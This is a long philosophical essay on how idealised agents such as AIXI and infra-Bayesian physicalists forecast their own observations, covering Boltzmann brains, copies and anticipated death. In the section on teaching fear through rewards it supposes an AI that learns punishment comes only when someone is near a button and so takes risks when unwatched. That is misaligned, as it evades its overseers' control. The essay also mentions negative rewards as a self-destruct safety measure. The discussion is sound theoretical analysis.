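A Boltzmann brain is a brain, or something that works like one, that forms when particles come together by chance in the right arrangement. It can have detailed false memories of a life on Earth. Such a brain is extraordinarily unlikely to form at any one place and time, but in a universe that is large or long-lived enough, they would form often and might vastly outnumber ordinary brains. Nearly all of them would soon fall apart, or see random radiation where they expected the night sky.

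Suppose two theories of the universe are equally likely at first. In both, one ordinary observer has Freya's exact memories. The second also contains a million Boltzmann brains with the same memories. If Freya uses self-sampling and counts only observers with her memories, each theory keeps its probability of 1/2, and she thinks the chance that she will see her world dissolve in the next few seconds is about 1/2. If she uses self-indication, the second theory becomes a million times as likely as the first, and she is almost certain that her world will dissolve.

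Self-sampling with a wider reference class can be more reassuring. Most Boltzmann brains have chaotic experiences, so if the class includes them all, Freya's orderly memories are already strong evidence against a universe full of such brains.

Srednicki and Hartle suggest waiting a few seconds. If the world looks normal, the combination of equal weights and the theory with a million Boltzmann brains has failed badly. Physicists could drop the theory, or keep it and give the Boltzmann brains zero weight. Srednicki and Hartle defend the second option as a working assumption. People who think they are Boltzmann brains have no reason to trust the physics behind that belief, since their memories of the evidence would be accidents too. The cosmologist Sean Carroll has made the same argument and calls such beliefs cognitively unstable.

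Jones and Müller doubt that waiting helps. After a normal minute, Freya remembers a normal minute, but the universe also contains Boltzmann brains with false memories of exactly that minute. If she counts all the observers who share her new memories, she expects just as strongly as before that she will dissolve.

The two sides use the weights differently. If Freya spreads her probability over whole futures once and then updates, the first normal second rules out her being one of the Boltzmann brains that were about to see radiation. In a universe with a million of these brains for each ordinary observer, she loses about 20 bits on that second and very little afterwards. If she counts observers afresh at every moment, she loses about 20 bits every second, or 72,000 bits in an hour. This is Dai's objection again, since weights on separate moments don't give her a forecast that can improve with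 experience.

Weighting copies of an agent by description length gives a different forecast from counting them. Carlsmith compares a Boltzmann brain to a copy of *Hamlet* somewhere in a library of all possible books. Another copy stands on a pedestal outside, and a short instruction is enough to find it. He reports that some people hope UDASSA, which uses this weighting, will dismiss Boltzmann brains, but he doesn't endorse the argument.

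A simple calculation supports the hope, at least for maps that only list coordinates. Suppose it takes 300 bits to locate the ordinary Freya, so that she gets 2^−300 of her universe's weight, and that Boltzmann brains with her memories appear at random in one of every 2^1,000 places. Because the weights of all the places sum to at most one, the expected total weight of the Boltzmann brains is at most about 2^−1,000, even if there are infinitely many of them. Freya is then at least about 2^700 times more likely to be the ordinary observer than a Boltzmann brain. A physicalist that searches for its own program, as Kosoy proposes, lacks this protection because it doesn't penalize locations that take many bits to specify. If a brief fluctuation counts as running the program, the search also finds the Boltzmann brains, and the agent needs some other way to weight them.

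The Solomonoff forecast gives the same answer without counting anyone. Freya's record so far is orderly, so a program that continues it with random radiation has to specify when the order stops. If this takes 60 extra bits, the program gets only 2^−60 of the weight of one that continues as before. Under Müller's postulate, the forecast's probabilities are also the actual chances of what happens to Freya, so she should expect an ordinary future however many Boltzmann brains there are. When the possible futures are all equally unrelated to her past, the forecast gives them roughly equal probabilities, as Elga's principle does.

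In cosmology, some physicists reject any theory that implies a universe full of Boltzmann brains, because in such a universe we would probably be Boltzmann brains, and we seem not to be. Jones and Müller conclude that this reasoning works only with a locating rule that counts observers roughly equally, and that no physical theory supplies that rule.

### Locating rules on both sides

Most of these disagreements can arise between two physicalists. One who counts observers gives green a probability of 1/4, and one who splits each world's probability evenly among its observers gives it 1/6. A phenomenalist can match either. It can even copy the Freya who counts afresh at every moment, by giving each further second of ordinary life a probability of one in a million. This would be a terrible prior over observations, but the physicalist forecasts it copies are equally terrible. A physicalist who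 wants to expect an ordinary future can instead choose a xerographic distribution that gives nearly all the weight to ordinary observers.

So the disagreement is about locating rules, and either side can adopt the forecasts a rule produces, though some rules produce none. Self-indication may give weights that add up to infinity, and UDASSA in its pure form gives no probabilities for what a person will see next. A physicalist who uses a rule without forecasts has no prediction for a phenomenalist to match or contradict.

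Particular priors can still differ a great deal. A phenomenalist with a Solomonoff prior and a physicalist who counts observers make opposite forecasts in a universe full of Boltzmann brains. If the physicalist counts afresh at each moment, the difference in their total losses grows without bound, so their priors are not within a constant factor of each other. The equivalence proof assumes that the physicalist weights locating maps by their length, so it doesn't cover this physicalist.

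The physicalist has to choose a locating rule explicitly. A phenomenalist who uses a Solomonoff prior makes a similar choice by choosing a universal computer, because the computer determines whether following a body through each split takes fewer bits than picking one of the bodies at the end.

Experience usually corrects a bad choice of computer, but it can lead copies of the same person toward opposite conclusions. Of the 1,024 physicists who come out of ten rounds in the machine, the one who has seen only green rooms has good evidence for a rule that favors green, and the one who has seen only blue rooms has equally good evidence for the opposite rule.

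## Can an agent that predicts only its own observations expect to die?

An agent that dies makes no further observations. A probability distribution over endless observation sequences leaves this possibility out, because every endless sequence has a next item. Bensinger argues that AIXI therefore can't foresee its own death. A physicalist seems able to foresee its own, since a world in which an anvil has flattened its computer is an ordinary physical world. If Bensinger is right, a phenomenalist and a physicalist can disagree about whether there will be a next observation.

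### The anvil

Suppose AIXI runs on a computer in a laboratory, with a camera and a robot arm. (This requires either impossible hardware or an approximation of AIXI.) The arm can reach an anvil, and AIXI considers dropping the anvil on the computer to see what happens. To predict the result, it uses the programs that fit its past observations, and these keep outputting observations after the anvil lands.

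*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. When Xia asks what AIXI would expect to experience, Bensinger says the answer depends on AIXI's history. If AIXI has only ever seen the laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing it. If its lens sometimes gets dirty, it may expect a clearer view once the camera is out of the way.

Xia suggests several repairs. The first relies on the fact that AIXI usually ignores rewards beyond some fixed horizon, which might work as well as expecting to die then. But the programmers set the horizon in advance, and the anvil can fall earlier. Xia then proposes adding programs that halt, or a third symbol, 2, that stands for death. Any program that prints something else after a 2 would be excluded.

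Bensinger replies that this makes death possible but still very improbable. Suppose program A fits everything AIXI has seen and outputs ordinary views of the laboratory after the anvil falls. Program B is the same, except that it halts once an anvil fills the camera's view. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, B has 2^−20, or about one millionth, of A's weight.

The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so experience can't change these odds. After a billion observations, the odds are still about a million to one against halting. A and B differ only in what they predict after an anvil falls on AIXI, and if B is right, the anvil destroys AIXI before it can update.

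Treating death as an endless blank input instead of a halt doesn't help much either. Xia points out that a Solomonoff reasoner that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should expect 2 and then zeros forever, so it can predict an endless null output. Bensinger accepts this but replies that AIXI's memories will look nothing like a countdown, because every earlier run of zeros gave way to a one and every punishment stopped. The shortest program that fits that history is unlikely to switch to permanent zeros just when the anvil falls. He compares AIXI to someone whose toaster has burned and cut them all morning, who has learned to expect another injury but has no reason to think the universe will end if they try again.

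### What the locating map does without a camera

Bensinger's calculation treats continuing as the default and stopping as an exception that takes extra bits to specify. This makes sense if the program generates pictures of the laboratory directly. But as Christiano argued, the shortest program for a long and varied record may well simulate a physical universe and use a map to locate the observations in it. The simulated physics would then already include the camera being flattened, and the program's next output would depend on how the map works.

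| How the map gets its bits | What it prints after the anvil falls |
|---|---|
| Reads the electric charge at fixed points in the laboratory | Whatever charge is there, perhaps steady zeros |
| Follows the atoms that made up the sensor | Noise from the debris |
| Searches for a camera of this design and reads it | Nothing, if the search never ends |

None of these maps gives an undisturbed view of the laboratory. To print one, the program would need extra bits for an instruction to compute what the camera would have recorded if it had survived.

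The searching map keeps running without printing anything, so it also needs no instruction to halt. The Solomonoff prior M already includes programs that do this. Wyeth makes the same point in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, saying that AIXI considers histories that end because some programs loop forever without further output. Bensinger posted comments from three anonymous AIXI specialists, one of whom estimated that AIXI initially assigns a probability of about 2^−K(t) to dying at step t, where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number t. The specialist guessed that the right experience could bring the probability close to 1.

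So the forecast depends on the lengths of the maps. If the searching map is 10 bits shorter than any other that fits, it outweighs each of the others by about 1,000 to one, and AIXI may predict that its observations will probably stop. If it is 10 bits longer, the odds are reversed. Bensinger is right that AIXI's past observations can't change these odds, since all the maps make the same predictions while the camera works, but his argument doesn't establish that the odds favor survival.

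The commenter Cyan argued that a program in which AIXI outlives its own hardware should be longer because it has to treat one piece of the universe as special. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every program AIXI takes seriously must do that, because it has to pick out the piece of the universe that produces AIXI's inputs. Both points seem correct. Every program needs code to locate the source of AIXI's inputs, and a program that keeps producing observations after that source is destroyed needs additional code.

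Bensinger also objected that a halting program describes the end of everything, not a world that goes on without AIXI. Cyan answered that the programs can model a whole universe, including times when the agent isn't in it. With the searching map, for example, the universe program goes on computing the laboratory, with an anvil lying on the wreckage, while the map prints nothing.

The simplest physicalist prior must also assign weights to the same maps. The equivalence proof extends to observations that stop, because if a universe and its map print x and then nothing, the single program that runs them both does the same. Each prior therefore gives "x and then nothing" at least a fixed fraction of the weight the other gives it, but the two can still disagree hugely on a single forecast.

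The answer is clearer for a physicalist agent that searches only for its own program. It expects no inputs after the anvil destroys the only computer running that program, because there are none left to find.

### Watching other machines break

People learn about death mostly from what happens to others. Bensinger says he can watch people die or suffer brain damage and draw conclusions about himself, because he thinks he is like them. AIXI can't do this in the same way, because none of its hypotheses can contain another AIXI.

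The commenter matheist wasn't convinced. Suppose several computable approximations of AIXI share a room with cameras and mirrors, and each can plug into the others and read their inputs. After enough time, the shortest program that fits everything one machine has seen may apply a single rule to all the machines, including that one. If someone then drops an anvil on one machine, the others can plug into the wreck and read garbage. By the same rule, each should expect its own inputs to become garbage if an anvil falls on it. Another reader had objected to a simpler version of this example, saying that a machine that sees another destroyed only receives a new input, and its own inputs don't end. That is true, but AIXI makes all its predictions by generalizing from inputs.

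In itaibn0's version, a single agent runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Suppose there are ten machines, each supplying a tenth of every observation, and the agent has seen four of them destroyed. Each time, that machine's share of the input went blank and its arm stopped responding. The rule that a machine's share goes blank when it breaks fits all four cases and also applies to the last machine. A program that makes an exception for the last machine needs an extra instruction. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the odds are now a million to one in favor of a completely blank input after the last machine breaks.

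A reader asked why the agent would mind losing machines, since a blank input from New York isn't the same as a lower reward. itaibn0 answered that if losing machines never made the agent's goals harder to achieve, even a reasoner that understood its physical nature would have no reason to care. If the losses do lower its rewards, the agent can learn that too. He made no claim about other kinds of damage, such as cutting the cables between the machines, which might split the agent into several.

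This example is a good answer to the claim that no experience could teach AIXI to expect an endless blank, but it needs an agent that can die piece by piece. An agent on a single computer can experience only partial damage. Xia suggests holding a magnet to a fuse, so that AIXI sees its right arm slow down. According to Wyeth, Hutter expects that the anvil problem won't matter in practice, because an agent can watch its arm through its camera and model its hardware.

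Bensinger doubts that AIXI would learn from partial damage to its computer that it would die if the computer were destroyed. Some people believe that brain damage impairs the mind but that complete destruction of the brain frees it, and AIXI might conclude the same about its computer. A commenter pointed out that people who believe in immortal souls still wear helmets where heavy objects might fall on them, but they may have other reasons to protect themselves, such as avoiding pain.

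### Teaching fear through rewards

Xia argues that AIXI doesn't need to understand death if its programmers can make it afraid. They could lower its reward a little when it starts to lift the anvil and raise its reward when it moves away from the edge of a volcano. A Solomonoff reasoner that has seen eight dangerous things punished should be very good at predicting the ninth.

Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn what its programmers punish, which isn't always what would destroy it. If it expects them to overlook some exotic danger, it has no reason to avoid that danger. It may also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near a button, and go to the edge of a cliff when nobody is watching. Finding that nothing bad happens there, it might jump if it suspected a large reward at the bottom. The programmers could teach it to expect an enormous punishment, but avoiding that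 punishment might then control everything it did. And if its job is to rescue mountain climbers, they can't simply punish it for going near cliffs.

Xia suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if something destroys its body. Bensinger thinks this false belief would either lead AIXI to other false beliefs or be corrected by evidence. An agent that never risked testing the belief would keep it, but it might also avoid many harmless things.

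Training of this kind could still prevent many ordinary accidents. Cyan remarked that his own children would have killed or maimed themselves long ago without parental supervision. But the training teaches AIXI to predict rewards, so AIXI could avoid every cliff and still be certain that its observations would continue after a fall. In that case, an outsider couldn't tell from its caution whether it expected to die.

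### Missing weight as a chance of death

The weight missing from M gives a formal way to represent death. In the earlier example of missing weight, the forecast after x gives 60 percent to a 0 and 30 percent to a 1, with 10 percent left over. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the 10 percent as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die at this step. For an agent that acts, the estimate is

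L = 1 − Σ P(e | history, action),

where the sum runs over every observation and reward e that the agent might receive next. If nothing arrives, the agent can't act again, because its rule for choosing actions needs an input to respond to.

Death might instead be a state in which the agent receives the same observation and zero reward forever. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximizing agent behaves the same way in either case. They compare an environment that has missing weight with one that assigns that weight to the death state. Every history in which the agent survives has the same probability and rewards in both environments, and the death state adds only zeros, so each plan has the same expected total reward in both.

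This supports one specialist, who saw no real distinction between the end of observations and a fixed observation such as "black" with a fixed reward. The two predictions differ, but this doesn't affect what AIXI does if the fixed reward is zero.

It also has the odd consequence that subtracting a constant from every reward can change whether the agent chooses to die. Suppose an agent can stay in a room that gives a reward of 0.3 per step, or take an action that certainly kills it. Death is worth zero, so the agent stays. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the room gives −0.7 per step but death is still worth zero, so the agent kills itself.

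Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which plan an agent prefers, because it lowers the value of every plan equally. When the agent can die, the subtraction lowers only the rewards it lives to receive. For an agent that knows its environment, the paper proves that if rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain immediate death whenever another action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a certainly fatal action as soon as it can. The designers' choice of reward scale therefore determines whether the agent seeks or avoids death, whereas infra-Bayesian physicalism has a rule that makes death the worst outcome.

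Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure, so that an AI would destroy itself once it was able to, before it became more dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal AI would also be dangerous.

### Surviving makes death seem less likely

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to use its experience to estimate its chance of dying. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses that make the same predictions about what it will see if it survives. Under the risky hypothesis, it has a 1 percent chance of dying at every step, and under the safe one, it never dies. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the odds on the risky hypothesis by 0.99, so they are about 37 to 100 after 100 steps and about 1 to 23,000 after 1,000. The odds fall this way even if the risky hypothesis is true and AIXI still has a 1 percent chance of dying at the next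 step.

Only death could move these odds back toward the risky hypothesis, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimated chance of death from the actions it actually takes approaches zero, even when the true risk doesn't.

AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying can still be high at particular moments. Suppose a 100-bit program prints everything AIXI will ever observe, given its actions. AIXI can then lose at most 100 bits in total on its forecasts. Each time it gives death a probability of 90 percent and survives, it loses more than 3 bits, so this can happen at most 30 times, however long it lives. This limit does not entirely rule out the specialist's guess that AIXI could become almost certain that it was about to die.

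A physicalist that updates on its own survival has the same tendency. Suppose it has watched many similar machines fail at a rate of 1 percent per step, and the hypothesis that its own machine is an exception takes 30 extra bits to specify. Each step it survives adds about 0.0145 bits of evidence for that hypothesis. After about 2,070 steps, it considers its machine as likely to be an exception as not. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the machine is unusual.

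Surviving doesn't teach AIXI that every action is safe. In another of the paper's examples, AIXI can stay safely where it is or jump off a cliff and die. Only surviving a jump would make it more confident that it could survive one. If it already believes that the cliff is deadly, it never jumps, so it keeps that belief.

### Missing weight as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing weight has much to do with death. Weight is missing because M has to include programs that get stuck, since no algorithm can identify them all. A program might get stuck searching for a whole number that doesn't exist, which would have nothing to do with the agent's hardware. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing weight tends to match an agent's chance of dying.

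They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then holds a whole set of probability distributions, each of which shares out the missing weight among the possible continuations in a different way. A third option, Solomonoff's normalization, rescales the forecast so that the probabilities add up to one, as Müller does. With the numbers above, the three readings give the following forecasts:

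| Reading of the missing 10 percent | Next bit is 0 | Next bit is 1 | No next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Ignorance | 60–70% | 30–40% | 0% |
| Normalization | 67% | 33% | 0% |

An agent that holds a set of distributions needs a rule for making decisions with them. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which in this setting gives a plan's lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, so the agent values every plan exactly as it would if the missing weight were a chance of death.

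With other rewards, the two readings can lead to different choices. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. The risky action has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The agent values a reward at the first step at half its amount, at the second step at a quarter, and so on. If it always takes the safe action, its total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1. If it always takes the risky action and the end of the interaction counts as death, its expected total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), or 2/3, so it should take the safe action.

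If the agent interprets silence as ignorance, it assumes that rewards continue. No reward in this example is below 1, so the worst case after a silence is 1 per step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, and the agent should take it. The probabilities and rewards are the same in both cases, and only the interpretation of the missing weight differs. If silence is in fact death, the agent has chosen the worse plan.

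Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst, and they suggest that someone may find a good philosophical reason for some form of normalization. An agent that normalizes would fit Bensinger's description completely, because it would assign death zero probability whatever it had seen.

### What survivors can check

Suppose two reasoners agree that if there is another observation, it will be a light with probability 0.9. The first gives a probability of 1/2 to there being another observation, and the second is certain of it. If the light appears, the first had given it a probability of 0.45 and the second 0.9, so the first's log loss is one bit higher. If there is no other observation, neither reasoner will be there to score its prediction.

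Survivors' records can therefore count against a forecast of death but never in its favor, even if the forecast was accurate. The reasoners could agree to score only their predictions of what they would see if they survived, but then their scores would always be equal. An outside observer could watch a thousand such agents and count how many stopped. An agent can also count other machines that were destroyed, but to apply the result to itself, it needs a rule that connects their hardware to its own future observations.

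A phenomenalist can match a physicalist's probability of death by letting the probabilities of its next observations sum to less than one, with the shortfall equal to the probability of death, or by adding a symbol for death. A phenomenalist whose prior covers only endless sequences can't do this, although it can still match every prediction that the physicalist makes on the assumption that it survives. The two may then disagree completely about whether an untried action is fatal, and if it is, neither can learn who was right by trying it.

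## Can a physicalist agent do without probabilities for its own observations?

The physicalists considered so far can forecast what they will see once they have a suitable rule for locating themselves. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism has no such rule. Its agent has beliefs about physics and about which programs the universe runs, and it chooses its actions based on those beliefs alone. If one copy of the agent is about to see red and another is about to see green, the theory does not assign a probability to being either copy, so there is no forecast for a phenomenalist to match.

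### Beliefs about programs and physics

A hypothesis in this theory covers both the physical state of the universe, across all of space and time, and the output of every program. Kosoy and Appel call a complete list of these outputs a computational universe. In one such list, a program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 63, and in another it outputs 42. Only one list is correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which.

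The two parts of a hypothesis are usually linked. An agent that hasn't worked out what a program will output also doesn't know what number will appear on the screen of a computer running it, but it knows that the two will match.

A hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. The agent has no opinion about which distribution in the set is right, and it judges each plan by the distribution under which that plan does worst. For example, if the set includes every possible bias of a coin, an agent that will get a dollar for heads plans as if it will get nothing. The weights in a distribution may add up to less than one, as in a semimeasure. The set also contains every mixture of its members and every distribution made by lowering a member's weights.

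The agent still gives ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses. The original theory doesn't specify this prior, but Kosoy told Filan that it should favor simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does.

### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel decide which programs the universe runs by asking whether the physical world would look different if a program had a different output. If a lamp lights up when the program outputs 1 and stays dark when it outputs 0, the universe runs the program. If the lamp does the same thing either way, and nothing else depends on the output, there is no reason to think the universe runs it.

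The bridge transform makes this test exact. It adds to each pair a third item, α, the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. Each universe is a list of program outputs. If every list in α gives the same output for a program, the physical facts determine that output, and the program counts as running. If the lists disagree, the program doesn't count as running, or runs only in part. Marcus Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, points out that 7 × 9 would count as not computed only if nobody had ever worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

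Write Γ for the set of computational universes, Φ for the set of physical states and Θ for the hypothesis. The bridge transform Br(Θ) contains every weighting θ of triples (y, α, x) that meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. Take any function s that replaces each computational universe with another (or with itself). Replace y with s(y) in every triple, delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then drop α. The resulting weighting of pairs must belong to Θ.

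In symbols, the conditions are

supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ, and pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ.

Here supp θ is the set of triples with positive weight, and elΓ is the set of pairs (y, α) with y in α. The operation (s × id)∗ makes the replacement, χ performs the deletion, and pr drops α. The second condition means that changing the outputs in any way that physics leaves open does not contradict the hypothesis.

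Suppose there is only one program, with output 0 or 1, and the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1. The hypothesis allows the pairs (0, off) and (1, on), with any probabilities. In the triple (1, {0, 1}, on), the output is 1 and the lamp is on, but physics leaves the output open. This triple fails because replacing the output 1 with 0 gives (0, {0, 1}, on), which survives since 0 is in the set {0, 1}, and dropping α then leaves the pair (0, on), which the hypothesis rules out.

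The triple (1, {1}, on) passes. If we replace 1 with 0, the second condition deletes the resulting triple. This leaves the empty weighting, which belongs to every hypothesis. The universe therefore runs the program.

Now suppose the lamp is always on. The pair (0, on) is then allowed, so (1, {0, 1}, on) passes and the program may not be running. But (1, {1}, on) still passes, so the program may be running.

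In an intermediate case, the lamp might be on with probability 0.8 when the output is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0. The two distributions then overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.2 for "off", so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 0.5.

### Why one distribution is not enough

An ordinary Bayesian would replace the set with a single distribution, which might give each output a probability of 1/2 in the case of the lamp that is always on. Nothing physical depends on the program, so the transform ought to allow that the program isn't running. But if we put all the weight on triples that leave the output open and then replace every output with 0, the pair (0, on) gets a weight of 1. The hypothesis gives that pair only 1/2, so the weighting fails.

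The same thing happens with any single distribution. If we replace all the outputs with each possible value in turn, we find that a weighting can pass only if its total is at most one when each triple is counted once for every computational universe in its α. A weighting that adds up to one must therefore leave just one computational universe open, so every program is running. Weightings that leave more than one open can pass only if they add up to 1/2 or less, so the conclusion that everything always runs is not quite exact.

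A single distribution also distorts the agent's choices. To evaluate an action, the agent keeps only the part of the hypothesis in which its program outputs that action. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to raising its left hand and 0.1 to raising its right, and either would lead to a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 0.9 for the left hand and 0.1 for the right, so the agent would raise its right hand just because it had thought this unlikely. If the hypothesis instead contains every possible probability of raising either hand, both actions get a loss of 1.

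A related puzzle is whether the running of a program is an objective fact. If a hypothesis already asserts that 2 + 2 = 4, it leaves no other possible output for the addition, so the addition counts as running whatever the physical world is like. Which programs run then seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel tentatively answer that the agent is also part of the universe, so once it has learned a fact, the physical world contains a record of it. They haven't proved that different agents would agree about which programs run.

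### The red room and the green room

The agent locates itself by looking for its own program, which takes a history of actions and observations as input and outputs the next action. Suppose it is about to enter a red or a green room, where it will raise one hand. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts a red room, the agent considers whether the world would be different if its program, given red as input, chose the left hand rather than the right. If so, the universe runs the program on red, which in this theory is what it means for the agent to see a red room.

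If we ignore partial runs, the universe may run the program on neither input, on red only, on green only, or on both. The program might run on both if a machine copies the agent and sends one copy to each room. A hypothesis can assign a probability to "both", but it doesn't also assign one to being the copy in the red room.

The theory doesn't count copies that see the same thing separately. Eighty copies in red rooms count as one, because they all run the same program on the same input. Kosoy's defense of this, in conversation with Filan, resembles Christiano's puzzle about splitting a computer in two. If two servers side by side run two copies of an AI, it isn't clear whether a single computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors, also runs two copies. Kosoy concludes that the number of copies isn't well defined. Because the theory doesn't count copies, it doesn't need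 rules for weighting them, such as self-indication or UDASSA.

### Choosing without a forecast

The agent chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every possible history. For each policy, it considers only the weightings in which its program follows that policy and finds the highest expected loss among them. It then picks the policy whose highest expected loss is lowest.

The loss depends only on what programs output and which ones the universe runs. A selfish agent might want the universe to run the agent's program on the experience of a warm bath. An agent that wants paper clips would care about programs that simulate a physical world with paper clips in it, so it values a simulated paper clip as much as any other. Kosoy and Appel don't define loss in terms of physical states because different hypotheses can describe physics differently. A hypothesis that uses quantum fields would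 need another complicated bridge rule to specify where the paper clips are.

The agent fixes its policy in advance, but its actions still depend on evidence. Suppose that under one hypothesis the agent's program runs only in a red room, and under another only in a green room. The policy's action for a red room makes no difference under the second hypothesis, so the agent chooses that action by considering only the first. This has the same effect as ruling out the second hypothesis after seeing red. A hypothesis under which the program never runs doesn't affect the choice.

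A hypothesis in which nearly everything happens also has little influence on the agent's choice of policy. In a large enough universe, the agent's program might run on every possible history, including the chaotic histories that Boltzmann brains experience. Kosoy and Appel note that the policy would then hardly affect the loss, since everything happens whatever the agent does. So the agent can usually ignore such universes without deciding how likely it is to be a Boltzmann brain. This doesn't show that such universes are improbable, and Kosoy and Appel allow that one could invent loss functions for which they would matter.

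The agent needs a further rule to handle false memories. Someone could run its program on an invented past, and if the agent took responsibility for what that copy does, it could never trust its memory. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the policy to a history only if the universe also runs the program on the earlier stages of that history, with the actions the agent would have taken. Kosoy told Filan that this should make simple guarantees possible. For example, if a harmless experiment would reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The original work doesn't prove any such guarantee.

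### Can a forecast be recovered?

If only one copy of the agent exists and nobody simulates it, the theory agrees with the ordinary approach. Kosoy and Appel translate hypotheses about actions and observations into their framework and prove that every policy keeps the same expected loss, under conditions that exclude cases where the environment runs the agent on histories other than the real one. Under these conditions, a phenomenalist can match the physicalist, although either may need a set of distributions instead of one.

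With several copies, a forecast needs information that the theory doesn't supply. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a hypothesis gives the four possibilities these probabilities:

- neither room: 0.1
- red only: 0.3
- green only: 0.2
- both: 0.4

The universe runs the agent on red with probability 0.7 and on green with probability 0.6. As in the two-world example, these add up to more than one, so to get a forecast we have to split the 0.4 probability of "both" between red and green. Depending on the split, the probability of red can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

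A phenomenalist could keep all of these forecasts as a set, but would still miss a difference that an agent may care about a great deal. Suppose a fair coin sends the only copy of an agent to a red or green room, while a machine sends one copy to each. If we divide "both" evenly, red has a probability of 1/2 in either case. But Kosoy and Appel's suggested loss for a selfish agent depends only on its best-off copy. If red has a loss of 0 and green a loss of 1, the coin has an expected loss of 1/2, while the machine has a loss of 0.

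A phenomenalist would value the machine in the same way only if it were certain that it would see red, or green if it preferred green. Kosoy and Appel accept that one can redescribe a selfish physicalist as a Cartesian agent with a peculiar prior, but that prior must refer to the agent's program and, if there may be several copies, to its loss function too. Such a prior can reproduce the agent's choices, but it is hard to regard as a forecast because it changes with what the agent wants.

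This prior refers to the agent's program, so if the program is long, the prior is also very improbable to a Solomonoff reasoner, which could need a lot of data to learn to reason like a physicalist. A physicalist likewise finds a world with a Cartesian boundary improbable, because describing one requires the agent's program. Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring complexity on a computer that has the program built in, which might make the two views about equally probable for selfish agents.

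Quantum mechanics is a useful test of whether the theory can recover ordinary statistics. In Kosoy's construction, the hypothesis gives each measurable quantity its standard quantum probabilities but leaves the correlations between quantities unspecified. Taking the worst case then amounts to assuming that the universe runs as few programs as possible. According to *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the bridge transform gives the agent beliefs about which copies of it exist, where each copy has made different observations. The paper proves that the results are statistically consistent with the Copenhagen interpretation, in which each measurement has a single outcome.

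Kosoy had told Filan that the construction would involve no multiverse, except perhaps when people did strange experiments on themselves, but the finished paper treats it as a kind of many-worlds interpretation, with probabilities for sets of branches. So an agent can have beliefs that fit the usual statistics of experiments even if the theory never gives a probability that the agent is one particular copy.

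### The monotonicity principle

In the example of the lamp that is always on, the bridge transform could not rule out that the program was running. In general, an agent can become certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Kosoy's reason is that a more detailed description of the universe may always reveal further computations. For all the agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields might be running programs that involve suffering people.

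Because the agent judges policies by the worst case, this limits what it can want. Suppose it would like to use the losses in the middle column below, which make a green room worse than no experience at all:

| Inputs on which the universe runs the agent | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 0 | 6 |
| Green only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

If the agent knows that its program runs on red, it can't rule out that the program also runs on green, so it has to plan for a loss of 6 instead of 0. If it has no evidence that its program runs at all, the worst case is that the program runs only on green, with a loss of 10. The agent therefore does nothing to avoid a green room when the alternative is not existing.

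Kosoy and Appel conclude that one may as well require the loss never to go up when the universe runs more programs. They call this the monotonicity principle. With two rooms, "neither" must be at least as bad as any other outcome, and "both" at least as good. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst outcome, and making another copy of it never does harm. For an agent that cares about the whole world, the worst outcome is that everything is destroyed.

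Over a lifetime, their loss for selfish agents counts only the best-off copy, and it treats a copy that dies as if it had the worst possible continuation. Suppose an agent can visit up to three rooms, with a loss of 1 for each green one. If one copy sees red and then dies, the two rooms it missed count as green, so its loss is 2. If another copy sees red, green and red, its loss is 1, which is also the loss for the agent as a whole. This agent can therefore never prefer death, whereas AIXI's attitude to death depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative.

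The principle also qualifies what a physicalist expects in the anvil case. After the anvil destroys the only computer known to run the agent's program, the agent can't be certain that the program isn't running elsewhere. It still plans as though its inputs will stop, because that is the worst case.

The obvious objection is that people do consider some lives worse than nothing, and can imagine whole worlds that it would be better not to create. These preferences seem coherent. Kosoy and Appel accept that this is a problem and list four possible responses, roughly from most to least plausible:

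- Humans are not perfect physicalists. They may need an additional theory that predicts which of several copies they will experience being.
- Something is wrong with the mathematics.
- An agent can never be sure that death is the end. Someone who seems to prefer death to a terrible life may be giving some probability to an afterlife.
- The principle is right, and we should accept its consequences.

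The first response would bring back the locating rules that the theory was meant to avoid. The third doesn't fit a person who is convinced that death is the end and still prefers it to years of torture. Insisting that such a person must secretly expect an afterlife would be reading a belief into a preference just to save the theory.

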